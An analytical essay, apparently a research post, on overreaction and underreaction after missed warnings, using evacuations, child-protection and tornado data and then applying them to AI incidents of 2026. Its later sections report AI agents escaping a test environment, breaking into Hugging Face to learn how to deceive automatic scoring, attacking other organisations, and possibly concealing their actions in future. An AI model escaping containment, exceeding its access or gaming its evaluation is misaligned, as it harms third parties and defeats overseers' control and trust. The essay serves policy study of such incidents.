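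The second date, 19 May, does not fit the fear explanation well, because it was the day before the Moore tornado. Eight stations reversed that day, but fewer than five did on 20 May, when residents had fresh memories of the previous day's violent tornadoes. Evidently fear was not necessary for people to flee by car, nor was it enough to make large numbers flee. On the evening of 31 May, a huge tornado and televised instructions to leave also coincided with Friday traffic. The counts do not distinguish evacuees from other drivers, so nobody knows how many people fled.

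Flash floods killed 13 people in the same area that night, five more than the tornado, according to KGOU. The Weather Service had issued several flood warnings, but the public was largely unaware of the threat. This fits Dorf's argument that people guard against the last disaster and overlook other dangers, although a record-breaking tornado might have taken all their attention even without an earlier disaster.

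### Sonoma County and the fear of gridlock

On the night of 8 October 2017, wind-driven fires swept into Sonoma County, California, and killed 24 people there. County officials decided not to send an alert to every mobile phone in the area. According to HeraldNet, they feared it would reach people who were in no danger, cause unnecessary evacuations and block the roads for emergency vehicles. Zachary Hamill, the county's emergency services coordinator, defended the decision in Petaluma360's *Sonoma County's emergency alerts face scrutiny in wake of deadly wildfires*. If he had notified half a million people, he said, "people from Cloverdale to Petaluma would have started leaving."

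Hamill was describing roughly what had happened in Houston in 2005. The fear of a shadow evacuation was realistic, but this time it contributed to a deadly failure to warn people. The county telephoned landlines in the evacuation zones and sent messages to the relatively few people who had signed up. Many residents learned of the fires from neighbours or relatives.

State investigators found that Sonoma County's staff had not prepared for such fast fires and had an outdated understanding of the alert technology, according to The Press Democrat's *State issues report on flaws in Sonoma County wildfire alerts*. Insurance Journal's *California Officials Lacked Good Fire Alert Plan, Report Shows* (2018) reports that responsibilities overlapped and that two jobs had confusingly similar titles, alert originator and alert operator. James Gore, an elected county supervisor, told Government Technology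 that the lack of warnings was "our biggest black eye".

Sonoma County created a separate emergency management department, hired staff to run its alerts, and tested the alerts regularly. Its next major fire, the Kincade Fire, started at 9:27 p.m. on 23 October 2019. The county's *Kincade Fire Evacuation Order Matrix* shows how the mandatory evacuation orders expanded and then shrank.

| Date and time of order | People under mandatory orders |
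|---|---|
| Wednesday 23 October, 11:34 p.m. | 874 |
| Saturday 26 October, 10 a.m. | 44,131 |
| Saturday 26 October, 6:30 p.m. | 83,764 |
| Sunday 27 October, 4:30 a.m. | 186,651 |
| Monday 28 October, 2 p.m. | 136,148 |
| Wednesday 30 October, 1 p.m. | 3,381 |
| Sunday 3 November, 3 p.m. | 0 |

At the peak, nearly two-fifths of the county's population was under orders to leave. Forecasters had rated the fire weather for that Sunday as extremely critical, and gusts reached 103 mph in the hills. The fire destroyed 374 buildings and injured four people, but killed nobody.

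### Why the Kincade evacuation went well

The roads had to carry far fewer people than Houston's, and the county evacuated them in stages, announcing most of the orders by numbered zone. On Saturday evening, officials warned two zones, with 41,668 residents, that an order might follow, ten hours before it came on Sunday morning. Many evacuees did not have to go far. Petaluma, in the south of the county, took in people from Santa Rosa, and nearly 4,000 people used shelters.

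The largest single expansion of the 2019 Kincade Fire evacuations in Sonoma County added 102,887 people at 4:30 on Sunday morning, and about 61,000 of them had received no earlier evacuation warning. The county's *2019 Kincade Fire After Action Report* (2020) is therefore only partly right to credit officials with timing the evacuations for daylight to avoid the panic of earlier ones in the dark. The orders went well despite the hour, so preparation was probably more important than daylight.

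Some of that preparation was lucky. The electricity company PG&E had been cutting power to prevent its lines from starting fires, and the county had opened its emergency centre to deal with the blackouts. So staff were already at work when a Weather Service satellite detected the Kincade Fire, before anyone had reported it to fire dispatchers. Residents had been following official messages about the power for weeks. Government Technology's *Early Evacuation Helped Firefighters During the Kincade Fire* reports that the county also repeated its alerts through several systems. Once towns were empty, fire crews could protect houses instead of rescuing people.

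Traffic data are consistent with an orderly evacuation. *Traffic dynamics during the 2019 Kincade wildfire evacuation* (Rohaert, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2023) found that vehicles moved only about 3.5 km/h slower than normal at the same traffic density. Because the comparison is between equally dense traffic, it does not rule out long delays, but a journey of a day or more seems very unlikely.

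The Kincade Fire was also easier to escape than the 2017 fires, which reached neighbourhoods within minutes while people slept. It began near a town of 874 people, and officials had more than two days before they needed to evacuate any of the larger places. The evacuation still had problems. Fire managers from other parts of the state did not know the local roads, and they drew zones by hand on maps that did not match the county's digital ones. As the evacuation area grew, it took in some of the shelters and about half of the county's trained shelter staff.

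Part of the response was probably an overcorrection. Sheriff Mark Essick, who issued the evacuation orders, said afterwards that he did not think every area had needed to evacuate, particularly Bodega Bay on the coast. But the fire was threatening so many people that officials had no time to draw the boundaries more precisely. The Press Democrat's *Impact of Kincade fire in Sonoma County blunted by lessons from 2017* (2019) attributes the decision to evacuate as far as the sea, 30 miles from where the fire began, to fear of another disaster like the one in 2017.

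The known harm from this excess was mainly financial. Moody's Analytics estimated the county's lost economic output at $235 million, or about $1,260 for each person ordered to leave. American regulators at the time valued preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so the loss was equivalent to about 24 deaths, the number the county suffered in the 2017 fires. The fire itself caused some of the loss, and the evacuation also saved houses. On these figures, evacuating the coast was much harder to justify than evacuating the towns in the fire's path.

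Many residents left without waiting for instructions, as they had in Houston. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Wildfire Evacuation Decision and Departure Timing Using Large-Scale GPS Data*, used mobile device locations to infer where 5,166 residents lived and when they moved. About 33% of the evacuees left before officials had warned their area. Another 23% lived near but outside the evacuation zones and left after the first warnings or orders. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 2017 fires had made people more sensitive to the risk. But PG&E had cut power to about 93,000 customers that weekend, and some families may have left simply because they had no electricity.

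Inside the zones, by contrast, only 46% of the people the researchers could classify evacuated. The county's report puts compliance in the towns of Windsor and Healdsburg at almost 100%. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted anyone who stayed within five miles of home as not having evacuated. The 46% also excludes the 23% of residents who fitted no category, but even if all of them evacuated, the share for the zones as a whole would be only 58%. A survey after the same fire found that about 80% evacuated, so the true figure remains uncertain, but clearly some people in danger stayed despite the memory of 2017.

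### Do warnings become more frequent after a miss?

Finding out whether officials generally lower their alarm threshold after a disaster requires a count of similar decisions over several years, rather than individual cases. Two such counts exist, one for child protection in England and one for American tornado warnings, and they suggest opposite answers.

Peter Connelly, a 17-month-old boy known in the press as Baby P, died in Haringey, north London, although the council had placed him on its child protection register. In November 2008 a court convicted two men over his death, and a published summary of the official review brought intense criticism of the council. English councils must apply to a court to take a child into care. They made 369 applications between 10 and 20 November, up from 292 in the same period of 2007, according to Community Care (2008). The Independent's *Sharp rise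 in care applications after death of Baby P* reports that the monthly total reached 716 in December, nearly double the 367 in June. June had been unusually low, so the 26% rise over the same period of November 2007 is the fairer measure of the first reaction.

The increase lasted more than four years, and councils made 908 care applications in April 2013. Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils* (2013) shows that the change varied greatly between councils. Such a long rise fits learning or fear of blame better than fresh memory, though other pressures on families could also have raised the numbers.

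More applications to take children into care do not necessarily mean worse ones. *Three weeks in November, Three years on* (2012) surveyed more than 200 guardians appointed by Cafcass, the agency that represents children in these cases. It concluded that councils were applying in a more timely way than in 2008, especially in cases of neglect. Cafcass's chief executive, Anthony Douglas, had said that councils were becoming more "risk averse" but that he saw no evidence of children entering care needlessly. Both statements can be true if councils had previously waited too long. But the study looked only at cases that reached court, so it could not measure any harm to families whom social workers investigated without good reason. A judge also reviews each application before a child enters long-term care, while nobody reviews a family's decision to leave Houston.

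After the Joplin tornado of 22 May 2011, which killed about 160 people, American forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings. Brooks and Correia, in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, analysed every tornado warning from 1986 to 2016. In 2011 forecasters warned of 70% of tornadoes before they formed, but that share fell to 63% in 2012 and 47% in 2014. The average lead time of warnings issued in advance also fell, from 18.8 minutes in earlier years to 15.6 minutes in 2012–16.

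These figures may reflect a higher threshold for issuing warnings rather than a decline in skill, because the share of warnings that were false alarms also fell. "Our skill hasn't changed," Brooks said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The same article reports that forecasters' record on severe thunderstorm warnings, where nobody had been pressing them to reduce false alarms, barely changed in 2012.

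Reviews of the Joplin tornado disaster led critics to call for fewer false alarms, on the theory that people who hear too many stop taking shelter, and forecasters became more cautious about issuing warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* offers some support for this theory, having found more deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004 in areas with a higher share of false alarms. But the change also meant a fairly large increase in missed tornadoes, since Brooks and Correia's model implies that each percentage point cut from the false-alarm rate lowers the share of tornadoes with advance warning by about two points. Most of the additional misses were weak tornadoes, and forecasters still gave advance warning of most of the strong ones.

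The two records suggest that after a disaster, officials try to avoid whichever error people blame for it. Councils acted more often after critics blamed inaction in Haringey, while forecasters warned less often after critics blamed too many warnings in Joplin.

### Corrections that nobody notices

Cases like Garfagnana and El Reno are easy to find because thousands of people left home for a disaster that did not reach them. When officials improve a plan after a missed warning and the next alarm passes without trouble, there is little to report. A collection of well-known cases therefore makes overcorrection look more common than it is.

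Chance alone would also produce many pairs that resemble Katrina and Rita. In the hurricane model described earlier, careful officials can expect at least 76% of their evacuations to be false alarms. If 100 coastal regions each suffered a missed warning and none changed its evacuation threshold afterwards, about 76 or more would still find that their next evacuation was unnecessary. A writer could mistake any of these evacuations for an overreaction to the earlier disaster.

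A fair test would select missed warnings without regard to what happened next, then track how each place responded to its next warning. Nobody appears to have done this for evacuations. The closest is the traffic study by Hatzis and Klockow-McClain, who chose six metropolitan areas for their tornado risk rather than for a famous evacuation. One of the six covers Tuscaloosa and Birmingham in Alabama, where tornadoes on 27 April 2011 killed more than 200 people across the state. Over the next seven years, traffic counts showed no mass flight by car in response to any tornado warning in the area. The closest case was on 22 December 2011, when traffic reversed at 6 of the 47 stations, though Christmas shopping may explain some of that traffic.

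## AI incidents of 2026 and what Rita suggests about responding to them

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was evaluating AI agents when they got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and they obtained a limited amount of private data.

The attack followed a missed warning. In late May a team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how much the earlier finding mattered. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The company's technical report of the same day was more guarded, with "could have" in place of "should have", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in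 *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The attack on Hugging Face therefore corresponds to Katrina rather than Rita, though it did far less damage. An overcorrection would come in the reaction to that attack or to the next alarm.

### Who responded, and to what

| Response | When | Connection with the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training and adds safeguards | By late August | Direct, but some safeguards also prepare for its next model |
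| METR and Redwood Research investigate | Report on 26 August | Direct |
| Fifteen US states demand information from OpenAI | After the attack | Direct |
| Two members of Congress propose a ban on superintelligence | September | Not established |
| The European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | October | Direct, along with attacks by Anthropic's agents |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | Direct, along with other losses of control |
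| Anthropic delays a training run | Announced 30 November | Anthropic denies any |

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's request and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They also found that the agents could already produce the answers to their test, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. This corrected the first explanation, which Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* gave in late July, that the agents were stealing the answers. A rule written in July to protect answer keys would have missed the main problem. OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their report could not settle why the company missed the signs in May.

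OpenAI's response was the most restrictive. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the flagged activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The states have mostly asked for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI had kept it for internal use. The error matters because a rule that covered only released products would not have applied to the tests from which the agents escaped.

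*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack. His suit, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". Bonta adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though that count does not measure how serious the incidents were. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

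Bonta also alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's slightly different timeline, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected, and an internal alert on 19 July led the company to its own agents. On either account, OpenAI found out about a week late.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models attacked three organisations during testing. By 6 December the European Commission had only sent requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers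 dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers these incidents, since it exempts research (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission's enforcement powers also took effect only on 2 August, after the attack on Hugging Face.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Campaigners had called for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, so the idea predates the attack. The attack may have affected the bill's timing, but the two-month gap between them is not evidence that it did.

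Anthropic's delay is the response most easily mistaken for a reaction to the summer's attacks. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, states that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". A company has reason to present its caution as voluntary, and the attacks may have helped to raise Anthropic's standards. But no evidence contradicts the statement, and the fact that the delay came after July does not show that July's events caused it.

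On present evidence, none of these responses is an overcorrection. OpenAI's pause has the clearest link to the missed warning, but a critic would need to know how much money and time it took, and how much danger it removed, to call it excessive. OpenAI mentions "significant cost and delays" but gives no figure.

### Two alarms with quicker answers

In October 2026, PHP's developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).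 Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable.

The decoys proved that the flaws were usable, and attackers might have hit many more sites if owners had left them open and unfixed. The limits were therefore not necessarily a false alarm, even though no mass attack had arrived. They were also temporary and affected only the sites whose owners chose them. A measure that disrupts so little is worth taking even when an attack is fairly unlikely.

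The second alarm concerned lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a new attack and three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). By the end of that month the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, had concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main American standards based on lattices. On 3 December NIST, the agency responsible for those standards, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

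The panel expected the attack to improve, but it told organisations to keep moving to the new codes in the meantime. Without that advice, a frightened company might have stopped the move and kept older codes that a quantum computer could break. The Houston mayor's 2005 announcement lacked an equivalent sentence telling people in solid houses on high ground to stay where they were.

American officials issued another warning about encryption the same week. They urged a faster switch to the new codes because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's papers. Outsiders can check the results in those papers but not the unpublished discoveries.

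### Does the comparison with Rita hold?

The evacuation of Houston became dangerous because millions of people needed the same roads at once. After the July attack, the scarcest resource was probably people who could investigate it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) names three researchers from METR and Redwood who worked on the independent analysis. If five companies had serious incidents in the same month, they might all turn to the same few people, much as several care homes turned to one bus company before Rita.

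A hurried law could make this worse. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. One would place evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees. That could reveal problems early, but a government that required it everywhere at once would need many more qualified evaluators than a few small organisations can supply.

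Self-interest pushes AI developers towards too little protective action, whereas it pushed Houston households towards too much. Every family that left Houston gave the next one a reason to hurry, because the queue was growing. But a developer that pauses gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, and Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Something like a shadow evacuation is more likely among users, if hospitals, banks and website owners all switch off AI systems on the same day without being asked.

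Texas officials prepared for the damage Rita might do but neglected the dangers of the evacuation. The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. If a government had reacted to the July attack by ordering companies to withdraw every model with strong hacking skills, researchers might have lost the tools that helped them find the PHP flaws, leaving those flaws for someone else to discover. Banning dangerous tests would also create a risk. OpenAI runs its cybersecurity evaluations to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs, so a company that stopped testing could release a dangerous model without knowing it.

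Before stopping all training, officials should also look for a narrower measure that would prevent most of the harm. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during the same kind of evaluation. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and controls. That result comes from the company's own test, and those controls may not work as well against a different kind of failure. Still, it is a reason to try better controls on tests first.

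The biggest difference from Rita is that a pause in AI training is harder to judge afterwards. The evacuation had no effect on the hurricane, so within days everyone could see that the storm had missed Houston. A pause is meant to change the danger itself, so if nothing bad happens, it may have prevented a disaster or there may have been none to prevent. The PHP alarm had some of this problem too, even though its outcome came quickly.

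Without a visible outcome, it is hard to show that a response to a warning was excessive or negligent. If officials require a two-year halt and no disaster follows, supporters can say the halt worked, critics can say it was pointless, and an honest observer might not be able to tell who is right. If a company instead ignores a warning and gets through the next two years safely, that doesn't prove it was right either.

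AI developers have an advantage over weather forecasters because they can repeat parts of an incident, whereas nobody can rerun Hurricane Rita to test better traffic plans. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic. A better test would use records of a different incident that the monitoring's designers had not seen.

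### When the loss may be permanent

Rita could have killed thousands of people, but survivors would have rebuilt Houston. Some AI researchers fear an irreversible loss, such as humans permanently losing control of AI systems. Under the C/L rule, which compares the cost of acting with the loss it averts, a larger possible loss justifies action at a lower probability.

The rule needs to change for AI because a restriction may remove only part of the danger, whereas leaving a surge zone removes nearly all the danger of drowning in it. If a restriction removes a share r of the danger, it averts an average loss of prL, where p is the probability of disaster. Acting is worthwhile when prL exceeds C, so the threshold for p is C/(rL).

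Here is an example with invented numbers. After an incident, a government estimates a 5% chance of an AI disaster in the next six months, with a loss of 10,000 if it happens. It could require monitoring of all tests of advanced models, which would cost 5 and remove 60% of the danger. It could also halt the training of more advanced models for six months. The halt would cost 300 and remove only 75% of the danger, because some developers abroad would ignore it.

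By itself, the halt seems worth its cost of 300, since it averts an average loss of 0.05 × 0.75 × 10,000, or 375. But monitoring averts 300 at a cost of only 5, leaving 40% of the danger. If the halt then removes three-quarters of what remains, it averts only another 150 and is no longer worth 300.

| Measure | Cost | Threshold if the loss is 10,000 | Threshold if the loss is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
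| Monitoring | 5 | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| Halt without monitoring | 300 | 4% | 0.4% |
| Halt as well as monitoring | 300 | 10% | 1% |

Now suppose the disaster would be irreversible and the government puts the loss at 100,000. At the same 5% chance, the halt averts an expected loss of 1,500 even with monitoring in place, so it is clearly worthwhile. Two people could agree on the chance of disaster, the cost of a halt and how well each measure works, yet disagree about a halt because they differ on how bad the worst outcome would be.

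A huge L does not justify every restriction. If a halt only moves the work to less careful developers, r may be zero or negative, in which case no loss is large enough to make the halt worthwhile. r may therefore be the number most worth checking after an incident. It gets less attention than the probability of catastrophe and is probably easier to study.

### Will the response be too strong or too weak?

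Writers on AI use "warning shot" for an incident that reveals a serious danger before it causes a catastrophe. OpenAI and Axios both call the July attack a warning shot. Such an incident is useful only if people respond well to it, and writers have published arguments both that people will overreact and that they will underreact.

The first argument against a strong response is that it could do harm. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. In the terms used above, he believes a pause has a high C and perhaps a low r. He also runs a company that a compulsory pause would hurt, although he delayed its next model.

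Nora Belrose had made a fuller case against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), arguing that it would slow safety researchers, who learn by working with advanced models, and that developers in countries with looser rules might carry on. These effects depend on the kind of pause. Researchers could still study existing models if a pause only stopped the training of larger ones, but not if it required existing models to be shut down.

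Governments also risk fixing the wrong problem, because they tend to act on the first account of a disaster. The early explanation of the July attack needed correcting within five weeks. Birkland's criticism of how Congress reorganised emergency management after 11 September 2001 is a warning about creating a new department in response to a single event. A Department of Artificial Intelligence might be a good idea for other reasons, but its supporters would need to show which failure in July it would have prevented.

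Others expect the response to be too weak. Platformer argued in the week after OpenAI's disclosure that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. That was an early judgment, made before the investigation, the European inquiry and the California suit. But those responses mostly concern the conduct of one or two companies, and Axios reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If the researchers are right, a government could punish OpenAI, require stronger test environments and still leave most of the problem unsolved.

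Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal to slow down. He doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Forecasters at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. Nobody can yet check the model behind this estimate, but the estimate illustrates why the length of a pause is a poor measure of its effect.

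People can also get used to warnings. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that sceptics used to dismiss AI risk on the grounds that companies would have to obtain billions of dollars of computing power "magically". Companies then got the money by ordinary means. Each such step can seem normal once it has happened, and the July attack may too. The next incident could be harder to detect if more capable agents conceal their actions.

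So far, little evidence supports the fear of hasty restrictions. By early December, none of the government responses traced here had imposed a binding new rule on AI development, and the strictest limits were those companies had set for themselves. But it is too early to conclude that the reaction has peaked. Congress took 14 months after September 11 to create the Department of Homeland Security, and care applications in England stayed high for years after the Baby P case.

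Both predictions could also come true at once. The order to evacuate Galveston was sound, but the rush from inland Houston was excessive. An AI response could likewise be too weak where the danger is greatest and too strong elsewhere. For instance, after an incident in internal testing, a government might tighten the rules for public chatbots but not for the testing.

Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the company that suffered the attack, asked for a better-targeted response. In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he argued that an unprecedented event "deserves an unprecedented response". His requests included details of the hack for others in the industry to study, and $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences. He had an interest in the second request, but both would address the kind of attack that had occurred.

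### What governments and companies can prepare

The first thing to prepare is a list of measures that matches each kind of evidence to a response, and names the work that can continue. Like the ZIP-code zones in Texas, OpenAI's new monitoring rule is easy to understand. It applies to all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, so an engineer can tell whether a particular job is covered. A government plan could go further and set out stages like these:

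| Evidence | Measure | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| A severe alert that nobody can explain | Stop that test | All other work |
| An agent has left its test environment | Stop similar tests at that developer and warn the others | Released products and unrelated research |
| Agents at several developers have done so | Require monitoring and stronger isolation everywhere | Tests and training that meet the new standard |
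| Agents escape despite those controls | Halt the training of more capable models for a fixed time | Existing models, safety research and cyber defence |

These stages are only an illustration, but under them the 2026 attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents would clearly have called for the third stage and not, by themselves, the fourth. Someone who puts the loss at 100,000 in the example above might reasonably want to halt training sooner. It is better to argue about that choice now than in the week after an attack.

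Each stage also needs an estimate of the harm it would do. Officials should find out which hospitals, security teams and public services depend on a model before they have to decide whether to switch it off. They could also rehearse a shutdown and measure how long users take to move to an alternative. A meeting to agree on whom to call would leave the same gap as the Texas traffic exercises of June 2005. Planners should ask every developer which outside investigators it intends to call, and compare the answers.

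Expensive measures should have an expiry date. In the example, suppose monitoring is in place, the loss would be 10,000 and a halt costs 50 a month. There is a 75% chance that the danger is 2% and a 25% chance that it is 20%, and investigators will know which after a month. The average danger is 6.5%, so a fixed six-month halt averts an expected loss of 195 but costs 300, a net loss of 105. If officials instead impose a one-month halt and extend it only if the danger proves to be 20%, the net gain is 45 on average.

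Waiting a month for the findings before deciding whether to halt does better still, with an average gain of 62.5, assuming the investigation can proceed without a halt. OpenAI used its pause to move staff to security, safety and alignment, so stopping may sometimes be necessary to find out what went wrong.

Legislators rarely scale back laws as easily as Sonoma County scaled back its evacuation orders during the Kincade Fire. An expiry date makes supporters of a restriction show that it is still needed, but public attention may fade before the danger does, and the restriction could then lapse too early. Measures that impose little burden, such as monitoring, can therefore stay in force until someone shows that they don't work, and only the more burdensome ones need to expire unless officials renew them.

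Finally, governments should decide who will judge the evidence before an incident happens. The lattice results went to a panel of specialists and a standards agency with an obvious responsibility for the question. After the July attack, OpenAI chose its investigators and limited the period they examined. METR praised the access it received as "an excellent precedent", while Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. An assessor with a legal right to the records would not depend on the company's goodwill to see them.

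Requiring every developer to report losses of control to the same assessor would also prevent companies from avoiding scrutiny by keeping quiet. Bonta's suit relies partly on what OpenAI admitted, and lawyers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to admit less. The assessor needs protection too, or fear of blame could push its estimates up, as Italian officials expected after the L'Aquila trial. A fixed term would help, as would leaving the decision about a halt to an elected government, which would publish the assessor's estimate along with its own reasons.
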